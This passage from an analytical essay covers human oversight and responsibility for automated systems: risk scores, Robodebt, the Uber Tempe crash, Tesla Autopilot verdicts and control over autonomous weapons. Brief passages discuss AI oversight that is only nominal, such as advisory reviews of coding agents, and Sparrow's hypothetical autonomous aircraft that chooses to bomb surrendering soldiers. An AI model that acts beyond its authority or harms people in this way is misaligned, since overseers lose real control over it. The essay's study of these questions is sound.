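De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why these workers did better than the people in the experiments. The workers had other information, because they heard the call and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. The professionals in the European experiment knew only six facts about each applicant, and the software had used the same facts. The hotline workers also had experience of making these decisions without a score, and the researchers ask whether people hired after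 the software arrived would do as well. Finally, the workers could depart from most scores freely and from the highest ones with approval.

A less obvious reason may be that the software gave no explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to look at the records. The study can't show which of these factors mattered most, because the county never varied them.

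The kind of mistake probably mattered too. A missing family history is easy to find in the records, but a prejudice that software has learned from the same office's past decisions is harder to notice, because the records may contain it and the staff may share it. The hotline study is therefore good evidence that reviewers can catch factual errors in individual cases, but much weaker evidence that they can correct discrimination. After the hotline adopted the software, workers investigated slightly fewer calls about black children and slightly more about white children, but the software made no significant difference to racial disparities.

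Individual consideration also includes mercy, which can look like error in the statistics. In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using a risk score to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Judges could ignore it. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off. Those recommended for an alternative to prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed the cut-off, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of all offenders recommended for an alternative got one.

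Judges departed from the score especially for young defendants. Young people reoffend more, so the score rated them as high risks, but courts have traditionally been more lenient with them because they consider them less to blame. The new policy raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the increase would have been 15 points.

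The policy produced no detectable fall in reoffending, partly because of this leniency. Someone who counts only reoffending would say the judges were wrong to override the score, but the judges could answer that they were also deciding how much punishment a 19-year-old deserves, which the score didn't measure. Anyone calculating a judge's false override rate therefore has to decide first whether mercy counts as a mistake. Discretion also had drawbacks. In the version that Stevenson and Doleac published in 2024, following the recommendations strictly would have put fewer people behind bars overall, though young people would have received longer sentences.

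Judges can also be lenient unequally. Stevenson and Doleac found no effect on racial disparities across Virginia, but disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient to a white defendant with a high score than to a black defendant with the same score. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a similar finding from Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones.

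A score may even make people less likely to consider anything else. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, found that people became more averse to risk when they saw risk scores. In a task about government loans, this reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. A loan programme may exist to help people whom banks consider too risky, so a more accurate prediction could make its officials worse at their job. Virginia's judges resisted this pressure with young defendants, perhaps because they had a long tradition to rely on.

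Of the three kinds of fairness, individual consideration is the one for which experiments and field studies most strongly support involving a person, but only if that person knows something the software doesn't and has the authority to act on it. An agency that gives reviewers this authority should record for whom they do and don't make exceptions, since otherwise nobody will notice if the exceptions go mostly to one group.

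### The right to contest

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known case of a government removing human checks to save money. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to reclaim welfare payments from people it believed had earned more than they reported. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year, so the scheme divided the year's income evenly across the fortnights.

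Averaging a year's income gives the wrong answer for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other six months. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and the government demands money she doesn't owe.

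Staff used to have time to check only about 20,000 of the roughly 300,000 mismatches between tax and welfare records each year, and they could ask employers for payslips. The online system that started in 2016 instead told people to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the evidence, the system used the average. At its height, it started about as many cases in a week as staff had once handled in a year.

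The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Federal Court had found in 2021 that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. By the Royal Commission's figures, the scheme cost about A$565 million more than it brought in.

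Whether human review of every case would have helped depends on what the reviewer could do. Someone who checked only that the software had divided the income correctly would have approved nearly every debt, because the arithmetic was usually right. In the scheme's first year, before the online system was ready, staff worked on cases by hand and used averaging too. A reviewer who had to obtain payslips before claiming any money would have prevented most of the false debts. But this would have replaced the scheme's rule rather than checked its output, and brought back the slow work that the government wanted to avoid.

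The rule itself was unlawful, since average earnings don't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Only people with authority over the scheme could fix that. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the legislation. A caseworker who reached the same conclusion could have refused to sign, but the file would have gone to another caseworker. The European interviews suggest that few would have refused, because the professionals interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

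From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal outside the department repeatedly decided that averaging couldn't establish a debt. The department didn't appeal, a step that would have risked a binding judgment. It kept using the method on everyone else until November 2019, when the government conceded, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, that her debt was unlawful.

The evidence for having a person is strong here too, though it comes from history rather than experiments. Software could have accepted the student's payslips and recalculated her debt, perhaps faster than an official. But someone also had to be able to say that the government had no right to demand the payslips from her, and to make the government obey. That person must be independent of the agency and have power over the rule, and a caseworker in the loop normally has neither.

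Even then, a right to contest mainly protects the people who use it. Many people paid Robodebt demands because they assumed the government was right, or because they had thrown away the payslips that would have proved it wrong. People who won at the tribunal escaped their own debts, but the government kept sending letters to others in the same position. An agency that loses a challenge to its rule should have to stop using the rule and reopen earlier cases, including those of people who never complained.

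## Working out who answers for harm

Someone who successfully contests a false debt can get the money back, but no review can undo a death or injury caused by a system. The victims want to know who should answer for the harm. If only a person who controls a system can answer for it, every autonomous system seems to need an operator, even one who makes it no safer. Whether an operator is really needed depends on what kind of answer the victims are owed and what kind of control a person must have to give it.

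### Why nobody may be to blame

In a responsibility gap, it seems that someone should answer for a harm, but nobody meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn will make such cases increasingly common:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. They have to know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
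2. With an ordinary machine, someone usually has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for using it, and the manufacturer answers if it does something else. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, in response to surroundings its maker never saw. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do.
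4. So neither of them controls it, and holding either responsible would be unjust.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The lift's maker may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but can't predict what the lift will do on a particular day. The delay isn't an ordinary defect, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

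Matthias also considered having a human check a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He wrote that if every such program could have an expert to verify its diagnoses, nobody would need the program.

The argument is weakest where it infers a lack of control from unpredictable behaviour. Matthias dismisses statistical predictions because they don't guarantee anything about a single case. But a landlord who leaves a stair rotten is to blame when someone falls through it, even without knowing who would fall or when. A company that knows its cars sometimes fail to recognize pedestrians is in a similar position. The argument therefore works only for harms of a kind that nobody could have foreseen with reasonable care, and for foreseeable harms where the risk was reasonable to take. Many systems also stop learning before they go on sale, so their makers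 can at least test the version that people will use.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, a paper that shares its title with Article 36's, applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It has made no mistake about who they are, and it has reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considered three candidates for the dock:

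- The programmers. They may have warned the buyers about the risk. And if the machine really makes its own choices, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- The commanding officer. Officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. But the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choice.
- The machine. To blame it, we would have to be able to imagine punishing it, and it is hard to see what that would involve.

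Sparrow thinks the least we owe our enemies is that someone can answer for the decision to kill them. He concludes that it would be unethical to use a weapon if nobody can answer for its killings. In his view, requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem only for a while, because battles are getting faster and an enemy can jam the radio link. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may be relying on software that has already labelled each aircraft as friend or foe.

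This argument depends on a machine autonomous enough that its makers and users aren't to blame for what it does, but not autonomous enough to be blamed itself. Sparrow doesn't claim that such a machine exists. If a weapon is merely unpredictable, the officer remains responsible, by Sparrow's own comparison with artillery. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed another solution, in which someone accepts the blame in advance.

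### Four things that can go missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the debate has concentrated too much on blame. They distinguish four gaps:

- A culpability gap arises when people can't fairly blame anyone for a wrong. For example, a car crash might involve a driver, a carmaker, two software suppliers, data from other drivers and several regulators, none of whom could have predicted or prevented it alone.
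- A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their own actions to one another. A doctor who relies on opaque diagnostic software may be unable to tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis.
- A public accountability gap arises when officials can't explain or justify a decision to the public. Some American states hired private contractors to build software that allocated welfare benefits, and the contractors couldn't or wouldn't say why it had gone wrong.
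- An active responsibility gap arises before any harm, when people don't recognize their duty to prevent it or aren't able or motivated to carry it out. A manager at a technology company may sincerely believe that limiting her product's effects on privacy is somebody else's job.

These gaps need different remedies. Compensation may help the family of someone killed in a crash, but it doesn't tell them why the crash happened. An explanation may satisfy the patient even if nobody deserves blame. Training and clear duties can close an active responsibility gap, but they have to be in place before the harm occurs.

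None of the four requires a machine that learns. Large organizations have long had a "problem of many hands", where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to blame any of them. Robodebt harmed people using simple arithmetic, and those who received its demands struggled to get a justification for them. Opaque software makes the problem worse by giving more of those involved a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on such excuses will take less care, and that the public may look for a scapegoat.

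### Does the gap exist, and would it be bad?

Several philosophers think the worry about blame is exaggerated. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts that nobody is to blame in such cases. It could accept the same for autonomous systems if they lower the overall risk, minimize the risk to each individual and fail as rarely as is technically feasible.

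Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable. But they argue that while engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, nobody yet knows what reasonable care means for a system whose behaviour depends on several companies and its users. This argument is good when a kind of system is new, but it becomes weaker as regulators write such standards, so it supports writing them more than adding operators.

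Johannes Himmelreich disputes the premise about control in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), arguing that commanders do have control over whether an autonomous weapon causes harm and can be responsible because they are in command. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He thinks our ways of holding someone responsible, such as asking for reasons, criticizing, imposing a penalty or demanding that they change, are flexible enough to cope with new technology. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks those who believe in gaps to say exactly when one occurs and why it would matter. He finds the usual answers, about bad consequences and the ethics of war, unconvincing.

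Königs's challenge is useful because it separates the absence of a culprit from the harm that absence might cause. If companies might become careless, fines can discourage that without any finding of personal guilt, and if victims might go uncompensated, insurance can pay them. Neither remedy would satisfy someone who, like Sparrow, thinks respect for the dead requires that a person answer for killing them.

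In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that there is no responsibility gap, because a harm from an autonomous machine is either blameless, like some accidents, or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They argue that there may instead be a "control gap", where the machine exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable because it can't respond to reasons as well as it should.

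This diagnosis is more helpful to a designer, because a car that often fails to detect pedestrians has a control gap from the day it goes on the road, before anyone is hurt, and naming a culprit doesn't close that gap. The account is less complete for people bereaved by an accident that was no one's fault, who may still be owed an explanation.

John Danaher discussed how to close these gaps in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), but in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) he argues that some are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients may carry the burden of the choice for years, even if she chose as well as anyone could, and letting a machine choose would spare her that burden.

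This is plausible for culpability, but the two families would still want to know why the machine chose as it did, and the public would want to know who approved its rule. A hospital that welcomes the relief for its doctors should therefore name someone who can explain and defend the rule, even if that person isn't present when the machine applies it.

### The crash in Tempe

Philosophers worry that there may be nobody to blame, but in practice people often blame whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, an operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, and Elish argues that an operator can similarly protect the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame.

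The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows why the idea is useful and where it needs care. Uber was testing its own driving software at night in a Volvo travelling at 45 miles per hour. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, sat alone in the driver's seat. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The table combines the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) with details from *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

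| Time before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 seconds | Detected Herzberg, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path | Was glancing away from the road for an extended period |
| 1.5 seconds | Planned to steer around her as if she were a stationary object | Was still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognized a moving bicycle on a collision course | Was still looking down |
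| About 1 second | Did not brake hard, because Uber's design prevented it | Looked up at the road |
| 0.2 seconds | Alerted the operator that the car was slowing down | Was about to take the wheel |
| 0.02 seconds | Was still in control as the operator took over | Began to steer left |

The software detected Herzberg when the car was about 110 metres away. Each time it reclassified her, it restarted its tracking, so it didn't detect that she was moving into the car's path. By the time it alerted Vasquez, the car was less than four metres from Herzberg, too close for anyone to stop, and it hit her at 39 miles per hour.

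Uber relied on Vasquez alone to brake in an emergency. *Blind Spot* explains that developers had disabled the software's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically. According to the NTSB, Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

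The NTSB nevertheless named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their growing complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticized Arizona's oversight of the tests and noted that Herzberg had crossed illegally and that drugs may have impaired her judgment.

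Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) quotes the prosecutor saying Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to watch the road. The authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone.

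Vasquez only partly fits Elish's definition. She could do nothing useful after the alert, but she could have watched the road in the seconds before it, and the NTSB found no fatigue or impairment that would have stopped her. It is fair to blame her for not watching, but it is hard to defend that she alone faced criminal charges, when Uber had removed the other protections and relied on a kind of attention that people are known to lose.

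A prosecutor asks whether this operator could have watched the road that night, which she could, while a safety engineer asks how often operators in that seat will be watching when they are needed. If each operator looks away 5% of the time, and emergencies are just as likely then as at other times, a company whose cars have 100 emergencies should expect about five with nobody watching. Each of those five operators may deserve blame, but the company could predict the number, and only the company could reduce it for the whole fleet.

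Adding a person to an autonomous system can provide someone to blame without giving that person much control. Liability usually depends only on whether one individual could have acted differently, so a weak safeguard can be enough to make someone liable. Companies then have less reason to improve the safeguard, because its failures look like operator errors.

The pattern also appears outside cars. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, warns that operators of drone swarms in disasters may keep formal responsibility while losing any practical way to interrupt or disagree, because oversight has become a series of prompts to confirm. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a starker version among AI agents that write software. A reviewer may reject a change, but the review is only advice unless the rejection is connected to something that can stop the change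 from running. Jarmak's rule is to assign responsibility only where control exists. An organization can apply it by checking what would happen if the person it plans to hold responsible said no.

### Whom people blame

Experiments suggest that juries may not correct the imbalance. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether person or machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, as in Tempe, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues therefore warn against leaving safety standards for shared-control cars to juries.

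People also blame drivers who had little chance of avoiding a crash. In simulation studies described in TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), participants held the driver responsible even when they knew that this was unreasonable. Participants in one of these studies, by Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022), recognized that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most. So telling a jury about the limits of human attention may not change its verdict.

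When no human is driving, the bias may go the other way. In *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues described to participants crashes in which somebody else was at fault. Participants still held the maker of a self-driving car more liable than a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car in the same position. The self-driving car drew their attention, and they imagined ways it might have avoided the crash. Together, these studies suggest that a company could reduce its share of the blame by keeping a person at the wheel, even one who contributes little to safety, though none of them tested this directly.

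In medicine, the reviewer's legal risk depends on what the AI found. In a randomized study, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient when the radiologist had overruled an AI that flagged the bleed, compared with a little over half when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, its agreement did not clearly protect the radiologist.

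An earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), had different results. Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 Americans about a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose before the patient was harmed. Accepting advice to give the standard dose made the doctor's decision look more reasonable. Rejecting advice to give an unusual dose had no similar effect, even though the doctor then gave standard care.

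Such results give reviewers a reason to follow the machine. A radiologist who overrules a false alarm spares a patient further tests, and probably nobody will notice. If she overrules a correct alarm, the AI's output becomes evidence against her. She can protect herself by accepting every alarm, but then she no longer filters out the false ones, which is part of her job.

These experiments measure the first reactions of people reading short descriptions by themselves. Jurors hear lawyers and experts for days and then have to agree with one another. In a Florida case against Tesla, the jury did put most of the fault on the driver, but it also ordered Tesla to pay damages.

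### Answering for a system without operating it

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deliberately separates the two roles. The government can authorize a car as self-driving only if it drives safely and legally without someone monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. Each authorized car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, that answers for how it drives.

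While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. This "user-in-charge" must still stay fit to drive, carry insurance and respond if the car signals them to take over. If nobody is in that seat, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle. Regulators can fine the company behind the car, order it to put things right or withdraw its authorization. Companies and their senior managers can be prosecuted for hiding or falsifying safety information.

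The company answers for matters it controls, such as the design of the car and the honesty of its safety case. It doesn't simply inherit the driver's criminal liability, since nobody prosecutes it for dangerous driving. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, which could help explain what a prosecution leaves unexplained. This scheme separates answering for the car from operating it. It eases the paradox because someone with control answers for the car without a fallible person having to supervise each manoeuvre.

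Users could become the crumple zone again when the car signals them to take over, because a user who doesn't do so within the time allowed loses the immunity. The Act tries to limit this danger by requiring that the signal be clear, that the user have enough time to respond, and that the car handle the situation safely if nobody does. How well this protects users depends on the details of each authorization. In 2025 the government was aiming to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience to judge it by.

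The Act would also have done little for Vasquez. A test car that needs a safety driver doesn't qualify as self-driving, so the ordinary law on driving offences would have applied to her. The same is true of cars on sale that need constant supervision. For these, the Act mainly makes it an offence to market them in ways that could confuse people into thinking the cars drive themselves.

Strict liability requires compensation without proof of fault, but it doesn't settle who is to blame. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victims of a crash that the car causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the cost from whoever was responsible. The victims don't need to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was faulty. The European Union's new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats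 software as a product. It still requires victims to show a defect, though it makes this easier in complex cases. Showing a defect can be hard if a car is much safer than human drivers overall and has crashed for no obvious reason.

Strict liability also serves some of the purposes of blame, because a company that pays for every crash has a financial reason to prevent crashes. But it doesn't condemn a company for acting outrageously, and a rich company may treat the payments as an ordinary business expense. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that reforms of this kind may lead lawmakers to neglect moral responsibility altogether. These problems are a reason to keep duties to explain and penalties for wrongdoing alongside strict liability. Putting back an operator who can't explain the system or prevent the harm wouldn't solve them.

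Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. This too separates answering for harm from operating the machine. But a volunteer who can't influence what the weapons do has agreed to be a moral crumple zone. The arrangement is more reasonable if the person can inspect the tests and refuse to deploy the weapon, because they then answer for a decision they made.

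American courts have mostly divided fault between the parties. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle, and injured Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

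Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation, its third of about $129 million in total losses, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The jury assigned Tesla the smaller share of the fault but ordered it to pay nearly twice the total losses. McGee had already settled with the victims, and Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

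The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented the use of Autopilot on roads of this kind, watched the driver with a camera and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Tesla, not McGee, controlled these choices. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, that the missing features weren't industry custom in 2019, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. It also warns that such verdicts punish companies for adding any safety technology.

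The point about the accelerator is serious, because it means McGee had far more control over his car's speed than most supervisors of autonomous systems. The argument from custom is weaker. Since 2017, General Motors had offered a system that worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. If companies only had to match their competitors' standard, none would have a legal reason to be the first to deal with inattentive drivers.

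The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), last updated in July 2026, lists the appeal as pending, so the verdict may still change.

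Under shared fault, the driver still answers for operating the car, and the manufacturer answers for a design that made his mistake more likely or more dangerous. This describes what happened better than the prosecution in Tempe did, because a court can consider the driver's control and the manufacturer's together. But it leaves the human supervisor in place, and a jury divides the fault only after hearing the evidence, years after the crash.

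Most cases don't reach a jury. In September 2026, shortly before a trial, Tesla settled a lawsuit over a 2023 crash in California in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine, killing the Tesla's driver. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the terms are confidential and that Tesla has settled several similar cases since the Florida verdict. The families receive money, but the public, including people who drive the same cars, doesn't learn what went wrong or how much of the fault was Tesla's.

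## Deciding when control is exercised: the dispute over weapons

The Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for the crash because of design choices it had made long before. Governments disagree about whether such early choices give people enough control over weapons in war, or whether someone must still be able to stop an attack shortly before it happens. Their diplomats argued about this in Geneva until the early hours of 5 September 2026, and the text they agreed on leaves the question open.

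### Control before, during and after an attack

An imaginary defence system on a ship shows why timing matters. It detects a missile 21 kilometres away, approaching at 700 metres per second, which will hit the ship in 30 seconds. If an interceptor needs ten seconds to reach the missile and the captain wants time for a second attempt, anyone who has to approve the first shot has at most ten seconds to decide. If six missiles arrive together, that person has less than two seconds for each.

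The other is a drone that circles over a town for six hours and attacks military trucks. The officer who launches it believes that enemy soldiers are using the roads and that nearly all civilians have left. The officer has plenty of time to think, but their information gets older. Suppose there is a 5% chance each hour of something that would change the officer's mind, such as families coming home in similar trucks. That chance is about 0.04% over the ship's 30 seconds and about 26% over the drone's six hours.

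People can control either weapon at four points.

| When people act | Ship's defence system | Drone over the town | What this can't prevent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design and testing | Engineers simulate attacks and count wrong shots | Engineers measure how often it confuses farm trucks with military ones | Harm that depends on the circumstances of one attack |
| Limits before launch | Fire only at fast objects heading for the ship | Attack only trucks, in certain streets, for one hour, once | Harm from changes after launch |
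| Approval or veto during operation | Hardly any time for each missile, but an officer can pause the whole system | Enough time for each truck, if the radio link works | Harm that the operator can't see or can't stop in time |
| Review afterwards | Engineers correct faults before the next watch | Commanders stop further flights and find out who set the limits | The first harm |

Testing works best when the situations a weapon will face resemble one another. Missiles are fast and fly towards the ship, usually over open water, so engineers can simulate thousands of attacks. The drone's testers can't find out in advance whether destroying a particular truck is worth the danger to a clinic next door, because that depends on how much the truck matters to the battle that day. The laws of war require this judgment under the rule of proportionality, which makes an attack unlawful if the expected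 harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

Each limit set before launch deals with a different danger. If the flight is cut to one hour, the chance that the officer's judgment is out of date falls from 26% to 5%. Drawing the area more tightly can exclude the clinic. A limit on engagements, the strikes a weapon may carry out before someone authorizes more, restricts how many times the weapon can repeat a mistake. If its software mistakes a local make of lorry for an army truck, a drone with eight small missiles could hit eight lorries, but a limit of one gives someone a chance to notice the error after the first strike.

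Thirty seconds may be too short for the ship's crew to approve each shot, but that is a poor reason to give up human control while the system is running. The system may stay on all night, and an officer can pause it when a friendly helicopter takes off. A person could approve each of the drone's strikes, but an enemy may jam the link, so designers have to decide whether a drone that loses contact carries on, flies home or destroys itself. Even with a good link, approval achieves little if the person has only seconds to consider each target, as reports allege happened with AI-assisted targeting in Gaza.

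Review depends on records, and a weapon that explodes on its target destroys any it hasn't transmitted.

### Where specialists would place control

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied military targeting, argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the debate pays too little attention to how armed forces work in practice. In NATO's targeting process, commanders set objectives, analysts find and check targets, specialists choose weapons and estimate civilian harm, a commander approves the plan, and crews carry it out and assess the result. A pilot who drops a guided bomb through cloud may never see the target, and relies on other people's coordinates and legal assessments. Control is therefore spread over the whole process, even when no machine has chosen anything.

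This is a good description of ordinary bombing, and it makes the demand for one operator who understands everything look unrealistic. But the same process may not control an autonomous weapon equally well. In the pilot's case, people have chosen a particular building, headquarters can call the crew back until the bomb is released, and the bomb lands within a minute or so. The drone picks its own trucks, and hours may pass between the last human decision and the strike. Spreading control so widely also brings back the problem of many hands.

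Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, would drop the demand for human control in the final moments. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she proposes "meaningful human certification", arguing that people under stress are bad at identifying targets and that a well-tested machine may do better. People would still decide that a target is legitimate, and would certify the weapon only after rigorous tests had shown that it performs better than people in similar circumstances.

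This argument is convincing for the ship, since the tests can resemble the attacks. It is less convincing for the drone, because a certificate is valid only for conditions like those of the tests, and conditions in a town vary by street and by hour. Even a drone that never misidentified a truck could attack one when destroying it wasn't worth the harm to people nearby.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini think no single rule fits every weapon. In every case, they want people to prevent a malfunction from turning into an unlawful attack, to be answerable in court, and to ensure that moral agents make the decisions that affect life and limb. How much control this requires depends on the weapon and its use. Under the strictest control, a person selects each target. Under looser forms, a person approves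 the machine's choice or has a short time to veto it. They would apply the strictest control by default and allow exceptions only where states have agreed on them.

Defence against missiles is an obvious candidate for an exception, because its targets are objects and waiting is dangerous. The drone would need a person to choose which trucks it attacks until states agreed otherwise. This default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control, which is sensible while nobody can predict well how such weapons will behave in a town. But until states agreed to exempt them, it would also restrict missile defences that navies have used for decades, and states have been slow to reach agreement in the Geneva talks.

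The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. On this view, users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The argument appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript from the last week of the group's talks.

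This is the most useful of the four positions for a designer, because it ties the timing of control to how long a prediction stays good. The ship's captain can predict what the next interception will hit, but the drone's officer can't predict who will be driving through the town in five hours, so the flight has to be shorter, the area has to be emptier, or someone has to be able to intervene. The principle's weakness is that it sets no numerical limits, so two honest officers could disagree about whether two hours is too long.

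The ICRC would therefore add fixed rules. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because they would endanger soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target only through its use, such as carrying soldiers, and may be an ordinary bus again by the time of the strike. A tank doesn't change in this way, so the rule reduces the danger of outdated information without requiring anyone to monitor the target. The rule doesn't protect civilians who approach the tank after the weapon is launched.

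American policy refers to "judgment" rather than "control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some supervised defences against sudden attacks. The ship's system could therefore be exempt from a review that the drone would need.

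OpenAI's agreement to supply the Pentagon, which the company described in February 2026, still cited the 2023 version. The directive is a departmental policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress. It also lets the department decide what level of judgment is "appropriate" for a weapon the department itself wants. That flexibility suits weapons as different as the ship's and the drone's, but an outsider can't tell from the phrase what it would forbid.

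### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

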